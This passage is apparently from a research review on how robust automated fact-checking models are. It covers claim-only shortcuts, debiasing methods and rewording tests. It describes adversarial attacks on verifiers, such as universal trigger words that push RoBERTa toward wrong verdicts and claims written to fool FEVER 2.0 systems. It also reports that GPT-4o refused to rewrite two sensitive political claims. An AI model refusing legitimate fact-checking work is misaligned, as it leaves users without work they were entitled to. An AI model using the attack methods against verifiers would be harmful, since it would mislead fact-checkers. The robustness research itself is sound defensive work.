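The problem might be limited to artificial claims such as FEVER's. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) compared RoBERTa classifiers that read only the claim with RoBERTa verifiers that also read a second text. LIAR-Plus extends LIAR with a second text for each claim.

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
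|---|---|---|
| LIAR-Plus, six ratings | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| LIAR-Plus, true or false | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| FEVER, three verdicts | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 79.1% | 92.2% |

On FEVER, adding evidence raises the score by 27 points when there are three possible verdicts and by 13 when there are two. The eight-point gap between BERT and NSMN therefore understates how much a good verifier gains from evidence. On LIAR-Plus and MultiFC, adding the second text makes the results slightly worse, which Thorne and Vlachos attribute to the text not being real evidence for the claim. The 20.5% on LIAR-Plus is also about what always choosing the most common rating would score, so the model may have failed to learn the task.

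Thorne and Vlachos argue that the clues in real claims reflect the political views of the people who made them, while those in FEVER reflect annotators taking mental short cuts. Claim-only classifiers beat random guessing on more recent collections too, by between 6.5 and 26.7 points of macro-F1 on the four datasets tested by Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*

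Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, added a comparison that the FEVER studies lacked, with models that read only the evidence. They took 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, another American fact-checking site. The evidence for each claim was the ten snippets that Google returned when they searched for it, minus any from the site that had published the fact-check. If a model reasons from evidence to a verdict, it should do best with both inputs. These are the macro-F1 scores for BERT:

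| BERT reads | PolitiFact | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Both | 0.292 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, the model did clearly better when it could not see the claim it was judging. The search results for true and false claims evidently differ in ways unrelated to what the snippets establish. Hansen and colleagues point out that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" might return the same pages, and a model that reads only the evidence would then get one of the claims wrong.

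When Hansen and colleagues gave BERT both the claim and the evidence snippets, then removed the snippets one by one, its score hardly changed. BERT had relied mostly on the claim, although it would have done better with the evidence alone. Two simpler models, a random forest and a recurrent neural network, lost accuracy quickly as snippets were removed, so not every verifier takes this shortcut.

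The advantage of evidence alone is less secure on Snopes, where it is under 0.01. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) examined one possible cause, "leaked" evidence, meaning text that already contains or depends on a fact-checker's judgement of the claim. It found that a claim-only model beat an evidence-only model on Snopes claims without leaked evidence, and did at least as well on those with it. On PolitiFact, the evidence-only model was well ahead, as in the earlier study. A follow-up to Hansen and colleagues with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), reports that adding made-up statements to truthful evidence had little effect on a model's output. It concludes that the models respond to features of the evidence typical of fake news.

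Hansen and colleagues also tested whether wording clues from one site work on another. A claim-only BERT trained on Snopes scored 0.209 on PolitiFact, compared with 0.282 for one trained on PolitiFact itself, though the rating scales differed slightly. The Snopes model recognised 85% of PolitiFact's false claims and under 5% of its true ones. About 72% of the Snopes claims are false or mostly false, so the model seems to have learned mainly that claims are usually false. Wording clues that don't carry over between sites and a different share of false claims both contribute to a drop like this, but the shortcut argument explains only the effect of the wording.

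### Training verifiers to rely less on wording

Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too expensive to build, so they changed how much each existing example counts. Their method, *reweighting*, gives every training claim an extra weight α of zero or more and multiplies its training penalty by 1 + α. For each phrase, they calculate the weighted share of claims containing it that have each verdict, and take the largest share. They choose the weights that minimize the sum of these largest shares plus a term that penalizes extreme weights.

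Suppose 100 claims contain "did not", of which 83 are refuted, 11 are supported and 6 lack enough information. The phrase would stop predicting the verdict if each supported claim counted about 7.5 times and each claim without enough information about 14 times. Real claims contain many phrases, so the weights have to be a compromise between them. Even so, reweighting reduced the refuted share for "did not" from 83% to 35%, and the supported share for "at least one" from 90% to 37%.

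*Product of experts* is applied during training instead. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained a verifier alongside a claim-only classifier. They multiplied the probabilities the two models gave each verdict and rescaled the products to sum to one. The verifier's training penalty depended on this combined probability. After training, they discarded the claim-only classifier and used the verifier alone.

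In an example with two verdicts, the claim contains "did not". The claim-only classifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, while the verifier gives it 0.6.

| Correct verdict | Verifier's own probability for it | Combined probability | Penalty without the product | Penalty with the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Supported | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.67 |

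If the claim is refuted, the verdict can be predicted from the wording alone, so the verifier has little left to learn from the example. The penalty almost triples if the claim is supported, because the wording is then misleading. The verifier therefore learns most from claims whose wording suggests the wrong verdict.

It therefore learns little from much of the training data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, blame this for the lower scores that product-of-experts training can produce on ordinary test data. They proposed *confidence regularization*, which keeps every example but lowers the target certainty on the easy ones. An ordinary verifier first assigns probabilities to the possible verdicts for each training example. The method raises each probability to the power 1 − β and rescales them, where β is the probability that a claim-only classifier gave to the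 correct verdict. If the first verifier gave "refuted" a probability of 95% and β is 0.8, the new target is about 64%. A second verifier is trained to match these softer targets.

Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut beforehand. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by replacing the claim-only classifier with TinyBERT, which takes the claim and the evidence as input and learns shortcuts from both. The table shows accuracy for BERT before and after each kind of training. The five-run averages come from notes that Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) published with their data.

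| Method and experiment | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Schuster and colleagues, original paper | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Reweighting, Schuster and colleagues, average of five runs | 85.9% → 86.0% | 57.5% → 61.6% |
| Reweighting, Utama and colleagues | 85.8% → 85.5% | 57.9% → 61.7% |
| Product of experts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0% → 86.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
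| Product of experts, Utama and colleagues | 85.8% → 83.3% | 57.9% → 61.7% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT, Sanh and colleagues | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |
| Confidence regularization, Utama and colleagues | 85.8% → 86.4% | 57.9% → 60.5% |

Reweighting gives a small gain that other researchers have reproduced. BERT's loss of accuracy on ordinary FEVER mostly disappears over repeated runs, though ESIM lost almost five points there in the original paper. Results for product of experts vary more, with gains of about 4 to 10 points on the symmetric set and losses of zero to almost 4 on ordinary FEVER. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report the largest gain but don't report variation between runs on FEVER. The symmetric scores of Sanh and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the largest gain may be partly due to chance.

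Most of the gap remains in every case. Reweighting makes the telltale phrases almost useless as predictors but recovers only about 4 of the 28 points that BERT lost. Verifiers may be picking up subtler clues than two-word phrases, or much of the drop may come from missing small differences between sentences. The training may also leave the shortcut partly in place. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which used FEVER among other datasets, reports that information about the bias is easier to extract from models trained in these ways than from ordinary models. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) continues the work on product of experts by using several biased classifiers at once, but it still relies on the symmetric set to test for shortcuts in fact-checking.

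Removing every influence of wording would be a mistake. If a retriever finds nothing useful and a new claim comes from the same source as FEVER's, "did not" is a good reason to suspect that the claim is false, just as a high share of false claims would be. But the phrase should not outweigh evidence that settles the question. A verifier also has to read "not" to understand the claim. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make a similar point against methods that try to erase from a model whatever a claim-only classifier could use, because the task itself requires some of that information.

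### Higher scores on different pairs

Some later papers report much higher scores on the "symmetric" set, but not always on the same pairs. Schuster and colleagues released a second version with new cases, split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) lists the two versions separately and uses the original to compare with previous work. The second version appears easier. Utama and colleagues tested the same ordinary BERT on both, and it scored 57.9% on the original and 64.4% on the second.

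Thorne and Vlachos report 74.8% for BERT on the second version of the test before any correction, ten points above the figure from Utama and colleagues. The test version can't explain that difference, so the training or scoring must also have differed, and results can only be compared safely within a single paper.

The highest scores on symmetric pairs come from verifiers trained on such pairs. Thorne and Vlachos took verifiers trained on FEVER and trained them further on the 708 development pairs. BERT's score on the test pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, and RoBERTa's from 78.3% to 91.0%. But BERT's score on ordinary FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the additional pairs include no claims labelled "not enough information".

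To limit this forgetting, they used *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds a term to the training penalty:

penalty = penalty on the new pairs + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of a parameter after the original training, and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the verifier's original predictions are to that parameter, and λ sets the overall strength of the term. The term penalizes changes to parameters that matter for FEVER and leaves the rest free to change. With it, BERT scored 82.2% on FEVER, over three points higher than without it, and 85.1% on the symmetric test, two points lower.

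Mixing the 708 pairs into the original training data did not lower FEVER scores. RoBERTa's stayed at 88.1%, and it reached 87.0% on the symmetric test, although the new pairs made up less than 1% of the data. BERT gained less on that test, reaching 79.2%. The test pairs were built the same way as the added training pairs, so these results show that verifiers can learn to handle such pairs, but not whether they would rely less on wording elsewhere. VitaminC, a later dataset that Bekoulis and colleagues describe, uses contrastive evidence for both training and testing.

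## Rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged

If a verifier has learned to associate certain phrases with certain verdicts, rewording a claim can change the verdict even though the facts and evidence are the same. False claims often return in slightly different forms, and newsrooms use claim matching to find out whether someone has already checked them. Rewording can also make this search miss the old fact-check, and a journalist may then spend a day on a claim that a colleague settled last year. Researchers test these two failures separately and mostly use different remedies for them.

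### Checking that the meaning is the same

A test of rewording needs rewordings that keep the claim's original meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which tests scientific claims, has its annotators settle doubtful cases by treating two claims as different if any possible evidence would support one but not the other. Under this rule, "our method is 20% better" differs from "our method is 20.0001% better", because a measurement could come out at exactly 20%.

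The rule is hard to apply consistently. The same guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as one claim in two tones. By the rule, however, they are different claims, because a table in which the method wins nine of ten comparisons would refute "consistently" but not "arguably".

Automatic paraphrasing goes wrong far more often. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues altered FEVER claims in three ways and inspected about 100 results from each. The first method applied 61 handwritten rules to common sentence patterns; some rules kept the meaning and others negated it. The second used software that learns word replacements from a model's mistakes. The third used a paraphraser that swapped in synonyms and then translated the sentence into another language and back. The table shows how many of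 the resulting claims were grammatical, correctly labelled and within FEVER's guidelines.

| Source of claims | Valid claims | Average loss of FEVER score | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 89.5% | 63.2% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered FEVER claims | 97.0% | 44.8% | 43.5% |
| Learned replacements (best version) | 62.5% | 57.8% | 36.2% |
| Automatic paraphraser | 34.0% | 65.6% | 22.3% |

The loss is the distance from a perfect FEVER score, averaged over six fact-checking systems. *Potency* multiplies this loss by the share of valid claims. Two-thirds of the paraphraser's claims were faulty, and its potency was lower than that of ordinary test claims, even though it seemed to lower scores the most. Some of its paraphrases used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and others replaced a name with a pronoun. Even the handwritten rules made some errors, such as turning "Chinatown's producer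 is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

### Verifiers trained on FEVER

In 2019 the FEVER organisers ran a contest called FEVER 2.0. Some teams built fact-checking systems, others wrote claims to defeat them, and the builders could then submit repaired systems. According to *DeSePtion* (2020), the resulting collection has 1,174 development claims and 1,180 test claims, including some that the organisers made.

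*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports each system's *resilience*, its average FEVER score on claims that teams wrote to fool the systems. The average gives more weight to teams whose claims were more often valid. The system with the best ordinary FEVER score, 68.5%, had a resilience of 35.8%, and the most resilient system reached only 37.3%. The one team that submitted a repaired system raised its resilience from 32.9% to 36.6%, and its ordinary score also rose slightly.

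These figures are weak evidence about rewording because most of the hostile claims were difficult for other reasons, such as needing facts from several pages. The analysis includes only nine paraphrases. Eight systems judged them and chose the right verdict 43% of the time, but none ever found the right evidence as well, so every system had a FEVER score of zero. A correct verdict without the right evidence may be a lucky guess. The paraphrases restated Wikipedia sentences in vocabulary borrowed from other texts, which left a retriever few shared words to search for. Nine claims are too few for a reliable error rate, but the pattern suggests that the retriever is one weak part.

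The earlier experiment with handwritten rules separates the retriever's errors from the verifier's more clearly. When Thorne and colleagues gave two verifiers the gold evidence, accuracy still fell from 82.4% to 62.6% for one and from 83.6% to 60.7% for the other, so perfect retrieval would not have prevented these errors. Rewording alone probably lowered accuracy by less than 20 points, because the rules also included negations, and most of the systems lost more accuracy on negated claims than on claims that kept their meaning.

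Retrieval declined less in this experiment because the rules mostly reordered words and added common ones. Three of the four strongest systems found about 5 or 6 percentage points less of the gold evidence than before. The fourth, which used a trained classifier to select sentences, went from finding 71.5% of that evidence to finding 50.0%.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, show that a test can easily overstate a verifier's weakness if it changes the meaning of claims. They searched for single words that would push a RoBERTa verifier towards a wrong verdict when added to many different claims. The most effective words lowered its F1 on supported claims from 0.94 to 0.06. But many of these words were negations such as "nobody", which can make a true claim false, so the verifier was often right to change its answer.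 When the search also favoured words that preserved the meaning, F1 on supported claims fell only to 0.70.

Adding a word to a finished sentence usually makes it clumsy, so Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write fluent claims that contained one of the words and were based on a given piece of evidence. Given the evidence "Since the 19th century, some Romani have also migrated to the Americas", it wrote "Romani have moved to the Americas during the 19th century." The verifier's macro-F1 was 0.635 on 156 claims written with the meaning-preserving words, compared with 0.866 on ordinary FEVER claims.

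These are new claims about the same evidence, so they are not strict rewordings, and some are odd ("Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region"). Two annotators judged the correct verdicts with an agreement of only 0.38, and a third person settled their disagreements.

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) tested two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on 186 of the adversarial claims. They trained some copies on FEVER and others on either their own VitaminC data or MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

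| Training data | Base model, ordinary FEVER | Base model, 186 claims | Xlarge model, ordinary FEVER | Xlarge model, 186 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.07% | 3.33% | 96.47% | 32.80% |
| MNLI | 65.70% | 68.82% | 70.47% | 72.58% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.62% | 38.71% | 96.81% | 43.55% |
| VitaminC | 74.56% | 86.67% | 75.99% | 67.20% |

The smaller FEVER-trained model scored 3%, far worse than guessing, which means that the wording pushed it towards wrong answers. On these claims, the MNLI-trained models did about as well as on ordinary FEVER, and adding FEVER to their training lowered their scores by about 30 points. This fits the idea that the weakness comes from FEVER's own patterns of wording. But some of the gap is deliberate, since Atanasova and colleagues chose the words to mislead a verifier trained on FEVER.

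The sample is also small. With only 186 claims, chance alone can move a score near 33% or 69% by about 7 points in either direction. That is too little to explain the largest gaps, but Schuster and colleagues warn that results on this set vary a lot. The larger model did almost 30 points better than the smaller one after training on FEVER but almost 20 points worse after training on VitaminC, for no obvious reason. The scores of 3.33% and 86.67% may come from a different number of claims, since neither corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 186, while the other scores on this set do.

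### Language models as verifiers

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 38 ways of misleading a fact-checker by changing or inventing the claim. The attacker alters characters or words in 22 of them and generates whole sentences in the other 16. Most of the studies used the FEVER dataset, but they did not all use the same models, measures or limits on how much of a claim may change, so the attacks can't be ranked from their results.

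The findings range from complete failure to find the evidence to more moderate losses. In one experiment, researchers rephrased FEVER claims in a conversational style, and the share of relevant documents that a Wikipedia search tool found fell from 90% to 72.2%. Many people would phrase a claim this way to a chatbot, so this test is more realistic than most. The survey is less reliable on the quality of the rewritten claims. It describes the synonym-and-translation paraphraser as preserving fluency, though Thorne and colleagues had found grammatical errors in many of the claims it produced.

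*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested language models on claims with small changes. According to Liu and colleagues, the test covers 17 kinds of change and models including BERT, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 7B. Typos, phonetic misspellings and added statements that are true by definition did the most harm to both older verifiers and large language models. Llama 3 failed most often. Gemma was most robust when given few or no solved examples, and Mistral did better when it wrote out its reasoning first.

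All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and spelling mistakes are a different problem from new vocabulary or sentence structure. FACTEVAL shows that moving from BERT to a language model does not in itself remove the sensitivity to small changes, but it does not show how the strongest current models handle full paraphrases. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) describes how research has moved from altering individual words to generating fluent rewrites with language models. These rewrites are closer to what people encounter online, but they change more of the claim, which makes it harder to confirm that the meaning is unchanged.

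A test also needs a measure that captures changes in individual verdicts, which accuracy can hide. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* uses the *flip rate*, the percentage of claims whose predicted verdict changes in either direction after rewriting.

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some changes in verdict may have nothing to do with wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) controls for this by comparing a model's agreement across rewordings with its agreement across exact repeats. If a model gives the same verdict on 96% of repeated claims and 90% of reworded ones, rewording accounts for only 6 of the 10 percentage points of disagreement.

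JudgeSense applied this method to 25 judge models, using 880 items and four tasks. Rewording the judges' instructions reduced agreement on every task, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by no more than 0.057 on the others. Only two of the four losses passed the study's threshold for practical importance. The experiment did not reword the items being judged, but it still matters for fact-checkers that run on written instructions, because changing those instructions may alter verdicts on unchanged claims.

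### Missing an existing fact-check

The most detailed study of rewording in claim matching, by Magomere and colleagues, tested how well search systems handle the edits people make when they repost a claim. It covered six kinds of edit, most in a light and a heavy version.

| Edit | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Standard capitalisation | Everything in capitals |
| Typos and slang | Fewest characters changed | Most characters changed |
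| Negation | One negation | Two negations |
| Names | One replaced | All replaced |
| Language-model rewrite | Fewest characters changed | Most characters changed |
| Dialect | One version each in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois | – |

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received each claim with its fact-check and wrote up to five candidate edits of a given kind. A second copy of GPT-4o then rejected any candidate that the fact-check no longer covered or that a social media user would be unlikely to write. Negated claims can pass this filter because the same fact-check still applies.

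Magomere and colleagues edited test claims from two collections. CheckThat22 matches tweets with 14,231 claims that fact-checkers have already examined, averaging 19 words each. FactCheckTweet matches claims with 59,951 full articles, averaging 682 words each.

The search has two stages. First, an embedding model, called the retriever, turns each fact-check and each new claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. It then ranks the fact-checks by how close their embeddings are to the claim's. This stage is fast because the fact-checks' embeddings can be stored in advance. A second model, the reranker, then compares the top 50 results with the claim more closely and reorders them. It is slower, and it can't recover a fact-check that the retriever left out of the top 50.

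The study scores each ranking by *mean average precision* over the top 20 results (MAP@20). Precision at a given rank is the share of results down to that rank that are relevant. A claim's average precision is the mean of the precision at the ranks where its relevant fact-checks appear, counting zero for any missing from the top 20. MAP@20 is the mean of these scores over all claims. If a claim has only one relevant fact-check, its score is one divided by that fact-check's rank. Three such claims with their fact-checks in first, second and fifth place would score 1, 0.5 and 0.2, giving a MAP@20 of about 0.57, or 57 out of 100. A fall from first to second place therefore lowers such a claim's score ten times as much as a fall from tenth to twentieth.

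The next table shows how many points five retrievers gained or lost on CheckThat22 before any reranking. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, and the other four are embedding models.

| Retriever | All capitals | Most typos | One negation | All names replaced | Heaviest rewrite | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | −15.0 | +0.5 | −12.4 | −0.2 | −5.0 |
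| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 | −13.9 | +1.8 | −5.4 | +5.3 | −6.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.0 | −8.4 | +0.2 | −9.8 | +1.8 | −8.5 |
| sentence-t5-large | −9.9 | −5.4 | −27.2 | −5.4 | +1.7 | −3.2 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.1 | +0.7 | −1.2 |

Each large loss has a fairly specific cause. The model that lost 35.4 points treats "apple" and "Apple" as different inputs, while models that ignore case lost nothing. Converting all text to lower case before the search is easy and would remove most of this problem. BM25 is sensitive to typos because a misspelled word doesn't match its correct form. Magomere and colleagues suggest that sentence-t5-large handles negation badly because its training pushed the representations of contradictory sentences apart, which is useful for many other tasks.

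SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-v2 are both based on Mistral-7B, a much larger language model, and neither lost more than 3 points on any edit to CheckThat22. Magomere and colleagues attribute this to the size of the underlying model and perhaps to the social media text in its training data.

Rewrites by a language model did little harm on CheckThat22 and often helped, with changes between −1.7 and +5.3 points across all the retrievers. A language model tends to turn an untidy tweet into a plain sentence, which is closer to how a fact-checker would summarise the claim. On FactCheckTweet, however, the heaviest rewrites lowered all-mpnet-base-v2's score by 9.2 points and sentence-t5-large's by 6.1.

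Replacing every name also did much more damage on FactCheckTweet, where NV-Embed-v2 lost 13 points, compared with 0.3 on CheckThat22. A long article repeats the original names many times, which may make the mismatch worse. Some of these edits may also change the claim itself, as replacing "Harvard" with "Oxford" can, and ranking the article lower would then be reasonable.

The reranker recovered part of the loss. It reduced the drop caused by capitals on CheckThat22 from 35.4 points to 25.5 with all-distilroberta-v1, and the drop caused by heavy typos from 15.0 to 5.9 with BM25. But on the short texts of CheckThat22, it could also make a good ranking worse. It lowered the score of NV-Embed-v2 by 8.2 points when claims contained one negation. On the full articles of FactCheckTweet, it improved the ranking of edited claims for every retriever, perhaps because it could process much more of each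 article at once.

### A filter that rejects valid edits

In a sample of edits checked by people, the GPT-4o filter accepted none of the invalid ones and only 55.67% of the valid ones. This could make the test too easy, depending on which valid edits the filter discarded.

If the filter rejected valid edits at random, the test would be smaller but the average loss would stay about the same. But a cautious filter seems more likely to reject unusual wording, slang and heavy rewrites, which are also the edits a retriever is likely to handle poorly. Suppose a retriever loses 5 points on the valid edits that the filter accepts and would lose 15 on those it rejects. The measured loss would be 5 points, while the average over all valid edits would be about 9.4.

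The heavy versions are especially vulnerable to this problem. For typos and rewrites, Magomere and colleagues defined the heavy version as the candidate with the most changed characters among those the filter had not rejected. Light and heavy typos lowered BM25's score by almost the same amount, 15.2 and 15.0 points respectively. This would be expected if the filter had removed the most extreme edits, but GPT-4o's five candidates may also have been much alike to begin with.

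The reported losses are therefore better read as a cautious estimate than as a worst case. Running the retrievers on the valid edits that the filter rejected would show whether the losses are actually larger, and people have already identified some of those edits. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the size of the losses, because every model was tested on the same edits.

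### Remedies and their costs

The most robust embedding models need more storage and run more slowly, so Magomere and colleagues looked for ways to improve all-mpnet-base-v2, a small model that had 33.4 million downloads in a month at the time. They tried three remedies:

- *Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on real pairs of claims and fact-checks.
- *Knowledge distillation* trains it to give edited and unedited versions of a claim similar embeddings. The training set had 11,593 pairs generated in the same way as the test edits, which they expanded to 70,954 by pairing different edits of the same claim.
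- *Claim normalization* leaves the model alone and has GPT-4o rewrite each incoming post as a plain claim before the search.

Each cell for an edit gives two MAP@20 scores out of 100, first for the original claims and then for the edited ones. The last column uses 721 unedited claims from fact-checking organisations that work with the non-profit Meedan. These claims differ from the original ones in period, subject mix and platform.

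| Retriever and remedy | Typos | Names | Nigerian Pidgin | Claims from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2, no remedy | 76, 68 | 76, 66 | 74, 65 | 53 |
| Distillation | 83, 73 | 83, 77 | 81, 80 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning | 90, 77 | 89, 80 | 88, 80 | 60 |
| Normalization | 77, 78 | 76, 75 | 74, 73 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning and normalization | 89, 89 | 89, 87 | 88, 86 | 62 |
| NV-Embed-v2, no remedy | 98, 98 | 97, 97 | 97, 96 | 64 |

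Fine-tuning raises every score by making the model better at matching in general, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to typos. The gap between scores on original and misspelled claims grows from 8 points to 13. Normalization barely changes the scores on original claims and almost closes the gap. The two remedies work well together because they fix different problems.

Magomere and colleagues put the improvement at up to 17 points on CheckThat22 and 10 points on claims from elsewhere. Their detailed results include some larger gains, such as 21 points for misspelled claims with fine-tuning and normalization combined. The smaller gain on outside claims is the better guide to what a newsroom could expect, because the model had already trained on other claims from CheckThat22. Distillation, for example, adds 15 points on Nigerian Pidgin, a dialect for which the same generator also supplied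 training data, but only about 1 point on the outside claims.

Each remedy has drawbacks. Fine-tuning requires people to link claims with the right fact-checks. Distillation can use inexpensive synthetic pairs, but after either kind of training the system has to compute new embeddings for its whole archive. Normalization needs no training, but the system has to call a language model for every incoming post, which adds expense and delay. GPT-4o also refused to rewrite two claims that contained sensitive political or religious statements. That is a small number, but fact-checkers often want to find such claims.

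### Turning posts into plain claims

Claim normalization also helps human fact-checkers, who otherwise have to find the claim in a rambling post. *The CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2025) made it a contest task in 20 languages. Systems have to shorten a noisy social media post while keeping its central assertion. The English data contain 11,374 training posts and 1,285 test posts, but seven languages, including Bengali, Czech and Korean, have no training posts.

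The contest uses METEOR, the word-overlap measure from the first AVeriTeC contest, to compare each short version with a reference claim. This is a weak test of meaning because an output that drops "not" from a ten-word claim still matches nine of the ten words, and so may score higher than a faithful version in different words. The mistake may be harmless for claim matching, but a verifier given the normalized claim would check the opposite of what the person wrote. A normalizer therefore needs a stricter test if its output goes to a verifier than if it is used only for search.

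Real posts can also differ from the fact-checked claim by much more than a rewording. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, cite a German post arguing that a turnout below 50% would invalidate the "occupier statute". The matching fact-check summarises the claim as "Germany is an occupied country". The post only implies this, so a system has to infer it.

Their contest used posts that fact-checkers had linked to earlier fact-checks. Systems had to place a relevant fact-check among their first ten results. When the post and fact-check were in the same language, the winning system did this for 96.0% of posts, averaged over ten languages, compared with 81.2% for BM25 using English translations. When the languages could differ, the figures were 85.9% and 60.3%. Claim matching on real posts therefore works well within a language, at least by this measure, which counts first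 and tenth place equally.

Most systems did worse on Turkish and Polish, which were absent from the training data, and Peng and colleagues conclude that such languages remain a big challenge. Part of the difference probably has another cause, because BM25, which learns nothing from training examples, also scored below its average on both languages (79.0% and 73.2%). Those posts may be harder to match. The winner's lowest score was on English, which had plenty of training data but also 145,287 fact-checks to search through, compared with 8,796 in Polish.

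Better handling of rewording would not fix some of the remaining errors. In a sample of 100 pairs from the original data, about 15% of the matches depended on an image or video, so a system that read only the text could not have made them. Other apparent errors may be correct matches that nobody had recorded, since a manual check of search results for 87 posts found many valid links missing from the data.

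## Small edits that change the correct verdict

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake, keeping its verdict after an edit has changed the right answer. Aarnes and Setty (2026) give an example in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* in which the evidence shows American unemployment at 3.5% in February 2020. A language model correctly accepted a claim that the rate had fallen to 3.5%, but it also accepted the claim when the figure was changed to "six percent".

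Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model *fickle* when it changes its answer too easily and *obstinate* when it fails to change it. A paraphrase test catches only fickleness. A verifier that ignored every number in a claim would pass such a test, because paraphrasing doesn't change the numbers. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) describes a test that covers both. The model receives a paraphrased copy of a document, which should leave its answer unchanged, and a copy with an edited fact, which should change it.

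### Word overlap and remembered facts

The edit to the unemployment claim replaces one of its 17 words, so the false claim matches the evidence almost as closely as the true one. Schuster and colleagues note that evidence supporting a claim tends to share more words with it than evidence refuting it. A verifier can therefore learn to treat a close match as support.

A model's memory of the real unemployment rate helps it reject a claim that has been edited to give a false rate. But if the evidence changes instead, that memory biases the model towards the old verdict.

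In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models relied on memory. They asked the models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, deleted those sentences, and asked again, over several rounds. A model that depended on the evidence should soon have answered "not enough information", but the models often kept their verdicts. In one case, Llama 3 8B still called a claim about the rock band Queen "supported" without the sentence that settled it, and cited an unrelated sentence instead. Some of the verdicts may have been reasonable, since the remaining text can contain other valid evidence.

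A few trials of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, suggest that memory and word overlap can jointly affect a verdict. Schuster and colleagues gave it the claim that fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon. It answered "false" when the evidence gave a population of 91,757, and again when they changed the figure to 86,205, which made the claim true. Memory of the larger figure could explain this error. But GPT-3 also failed to accept "approximately 86k" and answered "true" only when the claim repeated 86,205 exactly. It therefore seems to have relied partly on matching text.

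Deng and colleagues propose training the model on each claim twice. It learns to give the correct verdict when all the sentences are present and to answer "not enough information" when the gold evidence is removed. Because annotators miss some evidence, three other language models first search for more relevant sentences, and the method also removes any that at least two of them find. On four datasets, models trained this way relied more on the evidence than ordinarily trained ones. However, learning to answer "not enough information" when evidence is missing is different from learning to reverse a verdict when the evidence supports the opposite one.

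### Contrastive pairs from Wikipedia revisions

To teach verifiers to reverse a verdict, VitaminC pairs one claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence from Wikipedia's editing history. Schuster and colleagues gathered about 200 million revisions from popular articles, the pages those articles link to, the articles used in FEVER, and pages about COVID-19. Many edits only tidy the language, so they trained a BERT classifier to pick out likely changes of fact. Annotators then examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 35% changed a fact.

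For each of these revisions, annotators wrote two claims where possible. The old sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, and the new sentence does the reverse. One revision updated the sales of Toyota's Prius cars:

| | Old sentence: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of the total | New sentence: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: under 5 million sold, over 65.5% of the total | Supported | Refuted |
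| Claim: over 5 million sold, under 65.5% of the total | Refuted | Supported |

The layout is the same as in the symmetric test set, but here a Wikipedia editor made the change. The annotators were told to avoid copying exact values, so none of the four figures in the sentences appears in either claim. A verifier has to work out that 4.7 is less than 5 and that 66.8 is more than 65.5, because it can't search for a matching number.

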